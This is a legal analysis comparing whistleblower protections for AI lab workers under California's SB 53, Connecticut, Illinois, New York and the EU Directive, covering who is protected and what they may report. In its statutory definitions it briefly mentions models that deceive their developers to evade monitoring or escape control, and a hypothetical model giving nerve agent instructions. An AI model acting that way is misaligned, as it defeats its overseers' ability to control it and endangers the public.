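### Connecticut and Illinois adopt the model

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), enacted as Public Act 26-15, has one section on frontier AI in its 74 pages and also regulates AI subscriptions and companion chatbots. The frontier section covers the same class of safety staff as California's law and uses the same 10^26 threshold. It also requires notices to staff and, at large developers, an anonymous internal reporting process. It does not require developers to publish a framework, release transparency reports or tell the state about incidents.

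Connecticut's law resembles SB 53 as it stood in March 2025, before California added the transparency duties, but it covers the smaller class of workers from the September version. In California, whistleblowers help enforce those duties. Connecticut has no such duties, so its safety staff can't report a breach of them and must show that they had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger. But the sponsors' original argument is stronger in Connecticut, because developers have fewer duties there and more of their dangerous conduct is therefore lawful.

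The drafters loosened some of California's terms. A large developer must give the anonymous reporter "reasonable" updates, where California requires monthly ones. Unlike California's, the definition of catastrophic risk leaves out a model that evades its developer's control, although CBIA's summary of the bill mentions this risk. The fine is at most $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million, but the attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction.

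The central ban is also oddly worded. It forbids a developer from making or enforcing a rule, policy or contract that lets managers retaliate against safety staff. A company could argue that the ban doesn't cover a manager who fires an engineer in violation of official policy. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the section's purpose, but the legislature could have avoided the question by banning retaliation directly.

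A further clause forbids policies that let a developer punish any employee for activity that section 31-51m already protects. This looks like the duplication that CBIA complained about, although it does no obvious harm. CBIA also reports that it helped to exclude private lawsuits from the frontier provisions. Other sections of the act, including the one on AI subscriptions, expressly exclude such lawsuits, but the frontier section does not. It gives the attorney general power to sue and makes its remedies additional to any others available in law. CBIA may have described the bargain correctly, but a worker's lawyer could still argue that the text allows a private lawsuit.

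Illinois adopted both of California's grounds for reporting. Section 20 of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets safety staff report either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. The act also requires an anonymous reporting process with monthly updates. California's SB 53 already requires the same thing, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is wrong to present the process as an improvement on California.

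The more important difference is in Section 90, which amends the Illinois Whistleblower Act, a law that applies to employers generally. The amendment bars employers from retaliating against an employee who discloses a violation of the new AI law in good faith. The Whistleblower Act already covered reports to government agencies and supervisors about violations of state law and about any "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". The amendment removes any doubt that the AI law counts and, unlike those older provisions, does not specify who must receive the report. Under Section 20, the AI-specific rules do not limit the general ones, including for employees outside the safety team.

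Those provisions address most of CBIA's concern about confusion. An Illinois safety researcher can use the special rules or the general law, and her employer cannot argue that the special rules displaced the general law. The provisions also make California's narrow definition of a covered employee much less harmful in Illinois. The product engineer who learns of a lawful but grave danger is not a covered employee in either state, but in Illinois she can use the Whistleblower Act.

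Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that the bill had broad bipartisan support and the approval of OpenAI and Anthropic. Approval of a whole bill is weak evidence of support for any one part of it. Still, the companies were willing to accept a frontier law in a state where every employee can report a public danger, which makes it more likely that they could have accepted a wider definition in California.

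The Illinois act also seems to contain a drafting error that could expose employee reports to public records requests. It exempts from the state's freedom of information law any "covered employee report made under Section 30", but employee reports are covered in section 20, not section 30. The number is probably left over from an earlier draft. Other exemptions may protect the reports anyway, but a developer would have an obvious interest in requesting them, so the legislature should correct the reference before the act takes effect in January.

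### How New York's protections disappeared

New York's RAISE Act began with stronger protections for workers. Bores's memo introducing the bill listed four requirements for AI laboratories, the third of which was not to fire employees who flag risks, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Section 1422, as described in Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (May 2025), would have prohibited large developers from silencing or punishing employees who told the company or the state attorney general about a substantial risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A worker could have asked a court for an injunction, and the company could have had to pay up to $10,000 per employee for each violation.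 According to Cooley, the section also covered contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers.

Published accounts disagree about when the whistleblower section was removed. Cooley, writing after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, says those amendments removed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, says an earlier amendment had already removed it before Hochul negotiated her changes. MultiState is more likely to be right. It distinguishes the earlier deletions from Hochul's, which it says removed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. It also has an explanation from Bores's office, which believed that New York labour law already covered "most (if not all) of the conduct" in the section. Cooley may have been comparing the final act with an early version of the bill.

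By MultiState's account, the sponsor himself dropped the section for a stated legal reason, while by Cooley's, it was removed during a negotiation in which the governor was demanding a weaker bill.

That negotiation produced most of the rest of the act. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then amends it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or to replace its entire text with California's law, and she and Bores settled on a mixture of the two texts. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, and she signed the amendment on 27 March (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

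The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with ten new sections, numbered 1420 to 1429, none of which protects employees. Section 1422, which used to contain the employee protections, now covers reporting safety incidents to the state. Members of the public can file reports too, so an employee presumably could, but the section gives her no protection if her employer finds out. Section 1423, titled "Loss of equity", provides only that a fall in the value of equity doesn't count as property damage under the act. It doesn't address threats to cancel departing employees' shares, such as those OpenAI made.

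Gluck, Davis Wright Tremaine and Cooley agree that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules. Some other summaries still describe the deleted rules. One in the National Law Review says the statute prohibits retaliation against employees who disclose risks. Best Law Firms' *New York’s RAISE Act’s Implications for AI Companies* combines those protections with the lower penalties that Hochul negotiated, so it describes a version of the law that never existed. A worker who relied on either summary could go to the attorney general wrongly believing that the RAISE Act protected her.

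It is less clear why New York's rewrite borrowed so much from California but left out its whistleblower chapter. Part of the reason may be that SB 53 puts its whistleblower rules in the Labor Code and its transparency duties elsewhere, so New York's drafters could copy the duties without dealing with the rules. They may also have shared Bores's view that labour law already protected whistleblowers, and seen no reason to add them. Both explanations are inferences. Bores's office gave that view to explain an earlier deletion, and it did not claim to speak for the governor.

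Bores's office was largely right about the conduct that workers may report. Section 740 applies to employees, former employees and individual contractors, and an activity likely to kill 100 people would normally be a danger to public health if the worker could describe it specifically enough. But his office addressed only what people may report, and whistleblower laws also govern how they report it. Under Section 740, a worker is normally expected to try her supervisor before she goes to a public body. The section does not require developers to run an anonymous channel, whereas California's safety staff have one at every large developer.

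### Two senses of "narrower"

New York's AI act contains no whistleblower protection, but the state's law as a whole may protect AI workers more broadly than California's, because section 740 covers people and dangers that both SB 53 and section 1102.5 leave out. Section 1424 of the act preserves that protection by stating that the act's duties do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law.

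| State | Whistleblower rules in its frontier AI law | Transparency duties for developers | Does general law protect reports of a danger that breaks no law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, for safety staff | Yes | Generally no |
| Connecticut | Yes, mainly for safety staff | No | Doubtful |
| Illinois | Yes, for safety staff | Yes, from 2027 and 2028 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
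| New York | No | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

Suppose a chatbot interface designer with no safety duties learns that an unreleased model gives usable instructions for a nerve agent and that managers plan to ship it anyway. If shipping it would break no law, she would probably have no protection in California for telling the attorney general. In New York she would have a good claim under section 740. In Illinois she could use the Whistleblower Act today and would still be able to from January. If she led the company's safety evaluations instead, California might protect her better, since SB 53 was written for people in that role and she could also use the anonymous channel.

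MultiState notes that most of the major developers are in California. This reduces New York's advantage, because many of the people who build frontier models work outside the state where section 740 is law.

New York's approach also exposes AI workers to the faults in its general whistleblower law, section 740. Senate Bill 7453, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law and the civil service law* (2025), would fix several of them. It would expressly cover a worker who reasonably believes that a dangerous activity *will* occur, which would help workers who report concerns about a model still in testing. It would also let a worker win by showing that her report was a motivating factor in the retaliation, and add damages for emotional distress. One of the senators who introduced the bill, Andrew Gounardes, also sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI law, in the Senate, so he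 evidently thinks that section 740 needs work.

The bill was referred to the Senate Labor Committee on 16 April 2025. Unless it becomes law before the two-year session closes at the end of 2026, its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and the RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027 with section 740 unchanged.

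## Should protection depend on a worker's job?

Section 740 would protect the interface designer who reports the nerve agent instructions, but SB 53 would not, because when a danger breaks no law, it protects only safety staff who report it. The laws also differ on people who are not on the developer's payroll. LawAI notes that frontier companies frequently use contractors for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find dangerous behaviour. A law that protects all of a developer's employees could therefore still exclude the contractors who run these tests.

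### The Directive's list

Article 4 of the Directive lists the people it protects. The list opens with the words "including, at least" (Better Regulation, *Article 4 Personal scope*, 2019), so member states may add to it but may not remove anyone. It names workers and the self-employed first. The Court of Justice treats anyone who works for pay under another person's direction as a worker, so an employer cannot take away a researcher's protection by relabelling her contract. The Directive also protects her if she really is self-employed.

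The list of protected people in EUR-Lex (2024), the EU's official database of law, also includes shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and anyone who works under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors or suppliers. That covers the staff of a company that tests models for a developer. Former workers can report what they learned in the job, and applicants can report what they learned while applying. For example, the list includes an engineer who hears at a job interview that the company skipped an evaluation.

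Article 4 then protects some people who haven't reported anything. EUR-Lex gives three groups:

- facilitators, who help someone make a report;
- third persons connected with the reporter who could suffer retaliation at work, such as colleagues and relatives;
- legal entities that the reporter owns, works for or is otherwise connected with through work.

A small AI evaluation company may depend on a few developers for its income and its access to models. If one of its employees reports a developer to the AI Office, the developer could end the contract, and the company might then dismiss her. The Directive protects the company as well as the employee, which none of the American laws compared here does.

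The Directive still excludes some reports, but a reporter's job duties don't affect whether she is protected. According to eucrim's *Whistleblowing Directive Published*, she must have had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true and fell within the Directive's scope, and she must have used one of the permitted routes.

### Who is a "covered employee"?

SB 53 defines a covered employee, in the text of section 1107 that the legal publisher FindLaw provides, as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". So the class depends on what counts as a critical safety incident, and there are four kinds:

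- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this.

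LawAI sets out a broad and a narrow reading of who counts as a covered employee. The broad reading includes all information-security staff, and perhaps a substantial share of the company, because anyone who protects the company's sensitive data is in some sense addressing the risk of unauthorised access to the weights. The narrow reading includes only the safety team, or even just the members who work on catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks the wording is broad enough to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety in some way, but expects that a court may have to decide.

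The text partly supports both sides. "Assessing, managing, or addressing" are alternatives, and nothing requires the work to be a person's main job. An engineer who maintains the system that monitors a model for deception would seem to qualify under the fourth kind of incident. But "responsible for" suggests a duty that the company has assigned, and the act separately preserves the rights of employees who are not covered, so the legislature must have meant to leave some people out. It also replaced an earlier draft that protected all employees. The most likely result is between the two readings, covering a security engineer who guards the weights but probably not a technician who resets passwords.

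Her case would be weaker in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly used nearly the same definition of a covered employee but narrowed the first kind of incident, so that unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, not just loss of property. The security engineer can reply that stolen weights could help someone make a weapon, but she cannot use the easier argument that the theft is itself a loss. Her case is stronger in Connecticut than in California, because the Connecticut General Assembly kept property loss in the definition and specified that property may be intangible.

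An employee who is unsure whether she is covered can look at the notices her employer gives out. Section 1107.1, as published by FindLaw, requires every frontier developer to inform covered employees of their rights. The developer can either send each of them a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it, or post a notice in the workplace and give an equivalent one to new covered employees and, periodically, to those who work remotely. A developer that chooses the yearly notice has to decide who is covered. An employee who received and acknowledged one would have good evidence if the company later claimed she was not covered. Not receiving one proves little, because the statute determines who is covered. A developer that posts a notice has to make the same decision for new and remote staff, but its longer-serving office staff may never receive a notice addressed to them.

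A worker's duties can also change before she reports a danger. Suppose a safety researcher discovers one in June, her manager moves her to the product team in July, and she writes to the attorney general in August. SB 53 protects a covered employee who discloses information, but by August her job no longer fits the definition. Her lawyer would argue that an employer can't remove her protection by reassigning her, and a court would probably be sympathetic. But the act doesn't address this, so she would be safer reporting before the move.

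### Everyone else on the payroll

Other employees in California rely on section 1102.5, which protects their reports of violations whether or not making them is part of their job. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves these rights for employees who are not covered, including the right to report violations of SB 53. SB 53 does leave out many potential whistleblowers, and Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, read this clause as an admission of that. Luskin also found the clause unclear, but its effect is fairly plain when read with section 1102.5. A product engineer can report any breach of SB 53, even that her company punished a colleague on the safety team for blowing the whistle.

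If the engineer learns of a danger that breaks no law, she could take the facts to a safety colleague. If those facts gave the colleague reasonable cause to believe the danger existed, the colleague could report it to the attorney general and would be protected. The engineer would have no protection for passing on the information, because California has no equivalent of the Directive's protection for facilitators.

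Luskin also mentions that California courts let an employee sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, even where no whistleblower statute applies. The policy normally has to come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation, and the engineer could argue that SB 53 itself establishes a policy favouring warnings about catastrophic risk. Her employer would answer that the legislature chose which employees could give those warnings, and that she is not one of them. The argument is worth making after a dismissal, but it would be unwise to rely on it when deciding whether to report.

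Connecticut and Illinois divide employees in the same way, and staff outside the safety team rely on their state's general whistleblower statute. Because Illinois's general statute already covers reports of public dangers, the main benefit of being a covered employee there is access to the anonymous internal process.

### Contractors and outside evaluators

The text of SB 53 refers only to employees. Some summaries mistakenly say that it also protects contractors, possibly because earlier drafts covered some of them. Section 1102.5 doesn't cover contractors either. It protects only employees, whom CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a California state university, calls "the protected class of individuals".

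A worker whose company calls them a contractor may still legally be an employee. California's Labor Code presumes that anyone who provides labour for pay is an employee unless the company proves that it doesn't control the work, that the work is outside its usual business, and that the worker has an established independent trade. A frontier developer would struggle to argue that testing models is outside its usual business. LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue in court that they are employees. The code exempts some professional and business-to-business arrangements from this test, so a specialist who advises several laboratories has a weaker case.

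Contractors who come through a staffing agency are usually the agency's employees. Section 1102.5, in FindLaw's text, also counts a "client employer" as an employer, meaning a business that obtains workers from a labour contractor for its usual work. California law already made client employers share liability for these workers' wages, as the California Legislature (2015) noted in a bill on retaliation. Under this definition, an agency worker who tests models could bring a claim against the developer itself if it retaliated against her for reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 has no matching clause for workers who report a danger that breaks no law.

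Illinois's Whistleblower Act has excluded independent contractors since 1 January 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Illinois Broadens Scope of Whistleblower Act*. Illinois uses a similar test, but in the Illinois General Assembly's text, an employer can satisfy the second condition by showing *either* that the work is outside its usual business *or* that the worker does it away from all the employer's premises. Someone who tests models from home for several laboratories could easily meet all the conditions and lose her protection, even though the laboratories depend on this work.

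Connecticut's definition of an employee is older and less precise. Justia's *2023 Connecticut General Statutes* (2023) defines one as any person "engaged in service to an employer in a business of his employer". A contractor could argue that she is engaged in service to the developer, but the developer would reply that the words "his employer" limit the definition to people who have an employer.

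Until January 2022, an employer in New York could defeat a whistleblower claim under section 740 of the Labor Law by showing that the claimant was an independent contractor, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* reproduces the amended section, which now counts contractors as employees if they are individuals who carry out work for the employer's business and are not employers themselves. This definition covers a red-teamer who works alone but may exclude one who hires an assistant.

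Employees of an outside evaluator face a different difficulty, because the developer whose conduct they want to report is not their employer. Section 740 protects reports about a practice "of the employer", so an evaluator in New York could probably dismiss a tester for reporting one of its clients. Section 1102.5 has no such restriction, so a tester in California can report any violation of law by anyone, and her employer may not punish her for it. The new clause in the Illinois Whistleblower Act likewise covers violations of the state's AI act by anyone, but the older clauses cover only the employer's own activities.

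It is less clear whether the *developer* may retaliate against an evaluator's employee. Connecticut's definition of a covered employee refers to an employee "of a frontier developer". California's and Illinois's refer only to "an employee" responsible for assessing the relevant risks, which describes a professional evaluator quite well. If she is covered, the developer may not make a contract that prevents her from going to the attorney general, and that includes a confidentiality agreement with her employer. But the surrounding provisions on notices and internal reporting are written as if covered employees were the developer's own staff, and LawAI, probably correctly, reads SB 53 as giving evaluation providers no protection. She could still argue that she is covered, since the legislature could have excluded her by using Connecticut's wording.

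Illinois has a particular reason to settle this point. Its act requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk and, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor may see unredacted documents, the developer may impose confidentiality requirements, and the audit report must list the personnel involved. Yet section 20 does not mention auditors or their staff.

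### Six people and one report

The table shows how these rules will apply to six people in January 2027. The first five each report a developer to a public authority. The sixth works at another laboratory, which punishes her because her husband, a safety researcher, reported his own employer. "Violation" means a report that the developer has broken the law, including a breach as the Directive defines it. "Danger" means a report of a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Each person is assumed to work in the place whose law applies.

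| | EU: the Directive | California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Connecticut: SB 5 and section 31-51m | Illinois: SB 315 and Whistleblower Act | New York: section 740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Violation | Violation and danger | Violation and danger | Violation and danger | Violation and danger |
| Product engineer outside the safety team | Violation | Violation | Violation; danger doubtful | Violation and danger | Violation and danger |
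| Contractor who tests models | Violation | Neither, unless legally an employee | Doubtful | Neither, unless legally an employee | Violation and danger |
| Employee of an outside evaluator | Violation | Violation, against her own employer | Probably violation, against her own employer | Violation of the AI act, against her own employer | Probably neither |
| Researcher who reports after leaving | Violation | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Violation and danger |
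| Spouse at another laboratory | Probably, if he reported a violation | Yes, if he reported a violation | No | No | No |

The Directive protects the most people, but New York law protects more kinds of reports by the people it covers. In Connecticut, whether the evaluator's employee is protected depends on section 31-51m. According to FindLaw's summary, that section covers an employee who reports a "violation or suspected violation" and does not specify who must have committed it.

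Whistleblowers in this industry are often former employees. Several who had left OpenAI signed the 2024 open letter by name. A company can't dismiss someone who has left, but it can sue her or damage her prospects elsewhere. The Directive and section 740 both expressly cover former workers. SB 53 refers only to an employee. Epstein Becker Green reported that federal appeals courts had split over whether former employees could bring whistleblower retaliation claims, with the Sixth Circuit allowing them and the Tenth rejecting them. Neither ruling binds a California court on a California statute, but the split shows that the word "employee" doesn't settle whether a law covers people who have left.

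If the researcher reported while still employed and the company then forced her out, all of these laws treat her as an employee who reported. Section 1102.5 also forbids a new employer from punishing her for reporting a violation in an earlier job, and the Illinois Whistleblower Act counts interfering with a former employee's later employment as retaliation. Her protection is less certain in three of the four states if she first reports after leaving.

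SB 53 does not protect a whistleblower's family members. LawAI criticises this omission, pointing out that in the Bay Area both spouses often work in AI. California's section 1102.5 partly fills the gap. It forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a member of her family has made a report that the section protects, even if the two work for different companies. The spouse in the table therefore has a claim if her husband reported a violation. She has no claim if he reported only a lawful danger, because SB 53 protects only him and section 1102.5 does not cover his report.

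The Directive's text covers relatives who could suffer retaliation in a work-related context, which seems to describe her. But recital 41 refers to relatives with a work connection to the reporter's employer, or to its customer or recipient of services, so a rival laboratory could dispute her claim. The Illinois and New York statutes mention families only to forbid threats about their immigration status.

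### Does a limit by role produce better reports?

The best argument for limiting SB 53's protection to safety staff is that they know most about the risks. LawAI accepts that the people responsible for handling critical safety incidents are likely to be best placed to assess a danger, so their reports should be better informed. It also says the attorney general's office needs access to specialist expertise to evaluate reports. Until the office has it, a large number of weak warnings could delay its response to a serious one.

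Differences in expertise could also explain why California lets every employee report a violation but only safety staff report a danger. Ordinary employees can tell that the company did not run a test it had promised, but most don't know enough to judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

But the law already excludes badly founded warnings, because even a covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. An interface designer with only a vague worry would fail that test, but one who had read the safety team's assessment and a message from the managers overruling it might know enough to pass. Limiting protection by role therefore makes a difference only for workers who have good grounds for a warning but whose jobs are not covered.

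The limit also matches only loosely who knows about problems. As LawAI observes, SB 53's section lets safety staff report violations of the transparency duties but does not clearly cover all the employees who carry out those duties. An employee who drafts a misleading transparency report has to use section 1102.5 instead. The omission of outside directors is stranger, because large developers must share internal safety reports with their directors every quarter, and a director could learn from them that management has ignored a warning. SB 53 does not protect her if she tells the attorney general, because she is not an employee. The Directive expressly covers non-executive directors.

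The limit is hardest to defend for contractors. If California wants warnings from people who understand the risks, a contractor whose job is to try to make a model produce weapon instructions is an obvious person to protect. Her expertise doesn't depend on whether she is an employee. She may also have more to fear than an employee, because a company can decline to renew a short contract without giving a reason.

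The statute also does not fit the other justification, that protecting fewer people means fewer leaks. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. SB 53's section for safety staff has no such exception. California therefore gives the employees who probably hold the most sensitive information a freer right to disclose than everyone else. This is an odd way to keep secrets inside the company, though it is a reasonable way to get serious warnings to the authorities.

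Limiting protection to certain kinds of work would be easier to defend if it covered everyone who does that work, whoever pays them. California could keep its special rule for people who assess, manage or address catastrophic risk and extend it to contractors, evaluators and auditors. Congress could go further by passing the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Grassley proposed in May 2025. According to Luskin, the act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role.

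## Must a report concern a breach of law, a danger or a catastrophe?

The Directive, SB 53 and Section 740 all protect a safety researcher employed by the developer, but only if she reports certain kinds of problems. Under the Directive, her report must concern a breach of EU law. Under SB 53, it must concern a violation of the act's own rules or a danger that comes from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines with casualty figures and a list of causes. Under Section 740, it must concern a violation of any law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of victims.

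### What counts as a breach of EU law

Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful under a covered EU law or that defeats the law's object or purpose. The second part of the definition is aimed at companies that comply with a rule's wording but evade its purpose. For example, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider that had an affiliate do part of the training, so that neither company's share passed the threshold, might not break any rule as written but would defeat the threshold's purpose.

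Article 87 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, applies the Directive to "infringements" of the Act. An employer could argue that cleverly avoiding the Act's rules is not an infringement. The employee would answer that Article 87 applies the whole Directive, including its definition of a breach. The employee probably has the better argument, but the point is unsettled.

The breach need not have happened yet. Article 5 covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that have occurred or are "very likely to occur", and about attempts to conceal them. A week before a launch, an engineer can therefore report that her managers have scheduled it without the evaluation the AI Act requires. She can also report that someone deleted the test logs to hide the missing evaluation. A rumour that another team might skip an evaluation next year would probably fall short of "very likely".

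The Directive does not require a breach to be serious. Even a late filing can be a breach, and although member states may let their authorities close clearly minor cases, the reporter remains protected. But the Directive does not cover a grave danger that involves no breach of EU law. Some national laws go further. France's covers threats to the general interest, and Ireland's covers dangers to health or safety.

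The AI Office's reporting tool accepts some reports for which the Directive gives no protection. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists "harmful practices" among the tool's subjects, alongside suspected infringements. A worker can therefore use the tool to report a practice that is harmful but lawful. The Directive protects her only if she had reasonable grounds to believe the practice was a breach.

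### Dangers with no casualty threshold

Until January 2022, New York's general whistleblower law normally protected employees only if they reported something both unlawful and substantially dangerous to the public, and courts required proof of an actual violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Protections Under Section 740*. In FindLaw's *Katz v. Quality Building Services*, a New York appeals court rejected a retaliation claim over an employer's alleged failure to check job applicants' legal status, because that failure did not endanger public health or safety. The law now covers reports of either a violation or a danger, even a lawful one, so an employee in that position could rely on the violation alone.

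The current text, as published by the New York State Senate, also protects an employee who threatens to disclose the problem to a supervisor or public body, or who refuses to take part in it. A tester who refuses to sign a misleading evaluation therefore has a claim even if she never reports it. Davis Wright Tremaine says that "law, rule or regulation" now includes executive orders and court and agency decisions.

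The words "substantial" and "specific" still exclude many concerns. An employee who writes that her company's models are becoming too powerful has not described a specific danger. She has a much better case if she writes that a particular model gave working instructions for a nerve agent in four of ten attempts and will be released on Monday. She does not have to estimate how many people would die. LawAI reads New York's law as covering significant harm to even one person.

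Illinois's general Whistleblower Act uses almost the same test. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* recommends this kind of test for AI laws too. It suggests that lawmakers worried about trade secrets could limit protection to reports made to a secure government office. That seems a better way to protect secrets than a high casualty threshold, since the number of potential victims has little to do with how much confidential information a report contains.

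### The parts of a catastrophic risk

SB 53's rule on dangers has two layers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, and the danger must result from a catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to serious harm on a large scale. That means that more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or that property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

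- it provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The casualty threshold is slightly easier to meet than it looks. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so an incident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 31 would meet it. An employee also doesn't have to predict a single death toll. If a model would most likely kill ten people but could foreseeably kill 500, the larger outcome may be a material risk. LawAI still worries that the threshold will deter reports, because the risks are novel and probabilistic and the harm is very hard to calculate. It also calls a threshold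 of more than 50 deaths unprecedented among laws of this kind.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of deaths through separate channels and at different times. If a model coached a hundred unconnected poisoners who each killed one person, the total would be twice the threshold, but no single incident would reach it. A pathogen that spread for a year from one release would presumably count as one incident.

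The list of causes also excludes some dangers. In analysing an earlier draft, LawAI gave the example of a model that provides terrorists with extremely effective guidance on conventional explosives. The signed law does not list conventional explosives either, so a warning about such a model would not qualify unless the danger also arose in one of the listed ways.

Three exclusions narrow the definition. A risk doesn't count if it comes from information publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. An employer could use this against a report about weapon instructions by pointing to a textbook. The employee could reply that a model that answers follow-up questions and corrects a novice's mistakes doesn't provide the information in a substantially similar form. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm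 from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate section excludes losses in the value of equity, so a fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

A model that could steal $2 billion from banks without supervision poses a catastrophic risk, but a purely financial loss may not be a danger to "public health or safety". The act requires courts to construe it liberally, which would help the employee. A lawyer would still advise her to explain how the theft could hurt people, for instance by stopping hospitals from paying for medicine.

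SB 53's whistleblower rules are in one respect broader than the rest of the law. Their definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models, while the transparency duties refer to *frontier* models, which must pass the 10^26 threshold. A safety researcher at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of the developer's smaller models.

Connecticut's final text omits loss of control from the list of causes. The omission looks accidental, because the definition of a covered employee still includes staff who manage that risk. A researcher whose job is to prevent loss of control could therefore be unable to report it as a danger in its own right.

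In practice she could often fit her report under the other causes, since the most obvious way for a runaway model to kill people is to do something that would be murder or a cyberattack. But Connecticut also defines a cyberattack narrowly. The attacker must both gain unauthorised access and impair the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying a database without altering anything would not qualify, though it might still be theft.

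### How safety duties make a danger illegal

The distinction between a danger and a breach matters less as legislators add safety duties. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, summarises the duties in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, which include incident reporting, model evaluation and internal governance. Each duty creates another possible breach for an employee to report, and a breach is usually easier to show than a danger because she does not have to prove anyone was at risk.

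Article 55 of the AI Act goes furthest, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate those risks as well as assess them. If an engineer learns that a released model could help a novice make a pathogen, and her company has done nothing about it, the danger is good evidence of a breach. For the largest models, the Directive's lack of a rule on dangers therefore matters less than it first appears.

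SB 53 contains no general duty to make models safe. Its duties concern honesty, reporting and keeping one's own promises:

| Duty under SB 53 | Which developers | A violation that an employee could report |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk | Large | Skipping a test that the framework promises |
| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Large | Quietly raising the level of risk that blocks a release |
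| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All; large ones must add summaries of risk assessments | Releasing a model with no report |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Large | Withholding an assessment |
| Report critical safety incidents | All | Missing the deadline |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All; for large ones, also about compliance with the framework | Publishing a test result that staff know is wrong |

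The act sets fines only for large developers, but an employee of a smaller frontier developer can still report a violation and claim protection.

Because the company writes the framework, it decides much of what its employees can report. Employees can point to a clear violation if the company breaks a promise to delay any model that scores above a stated level on a weapons test, but they have almost nothing to point to if it promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds. SB 53 thus gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague, although the framework must still cover ten subjects, including how the developer manages models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

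Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, object that developers need not disclose the specifics of a risk, or act on a newly discovered one, until harm has occurred. Staff therefore carry most of the burden of warning the state. The objection is largely right about new dangers in released models, but somewhat overstated. A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and if its framework promises action on new findings, it must keep that promise before anyone is hurt.

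The objection has more force for incidents. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Other amendments exempted false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Both changes reduced what companies must tell the public or the state, and so what their employees can report as a violation.

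California also has two definitions of a critical safety incident. The Labor Code definition, which determines who is a covered employee, includes access to or theft of model weights that causes only loss of property. The definition that determines what a company must report to the state requires death or bodily injury. If a competitor steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the company does not have to report the theft to the state, although the staff who guard against such thefts count as covered employees.

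New York workers will be able to report similar violations when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to *Connecticut's AI legislation*, a comparison of the state acts by the law firm Davis Polk, large developers in New York will have to publish a framework, submit summaries of risk assessments and disclose assessment results before releasing a model. Until then, a New York worker must show a danger or a breach of some other law.

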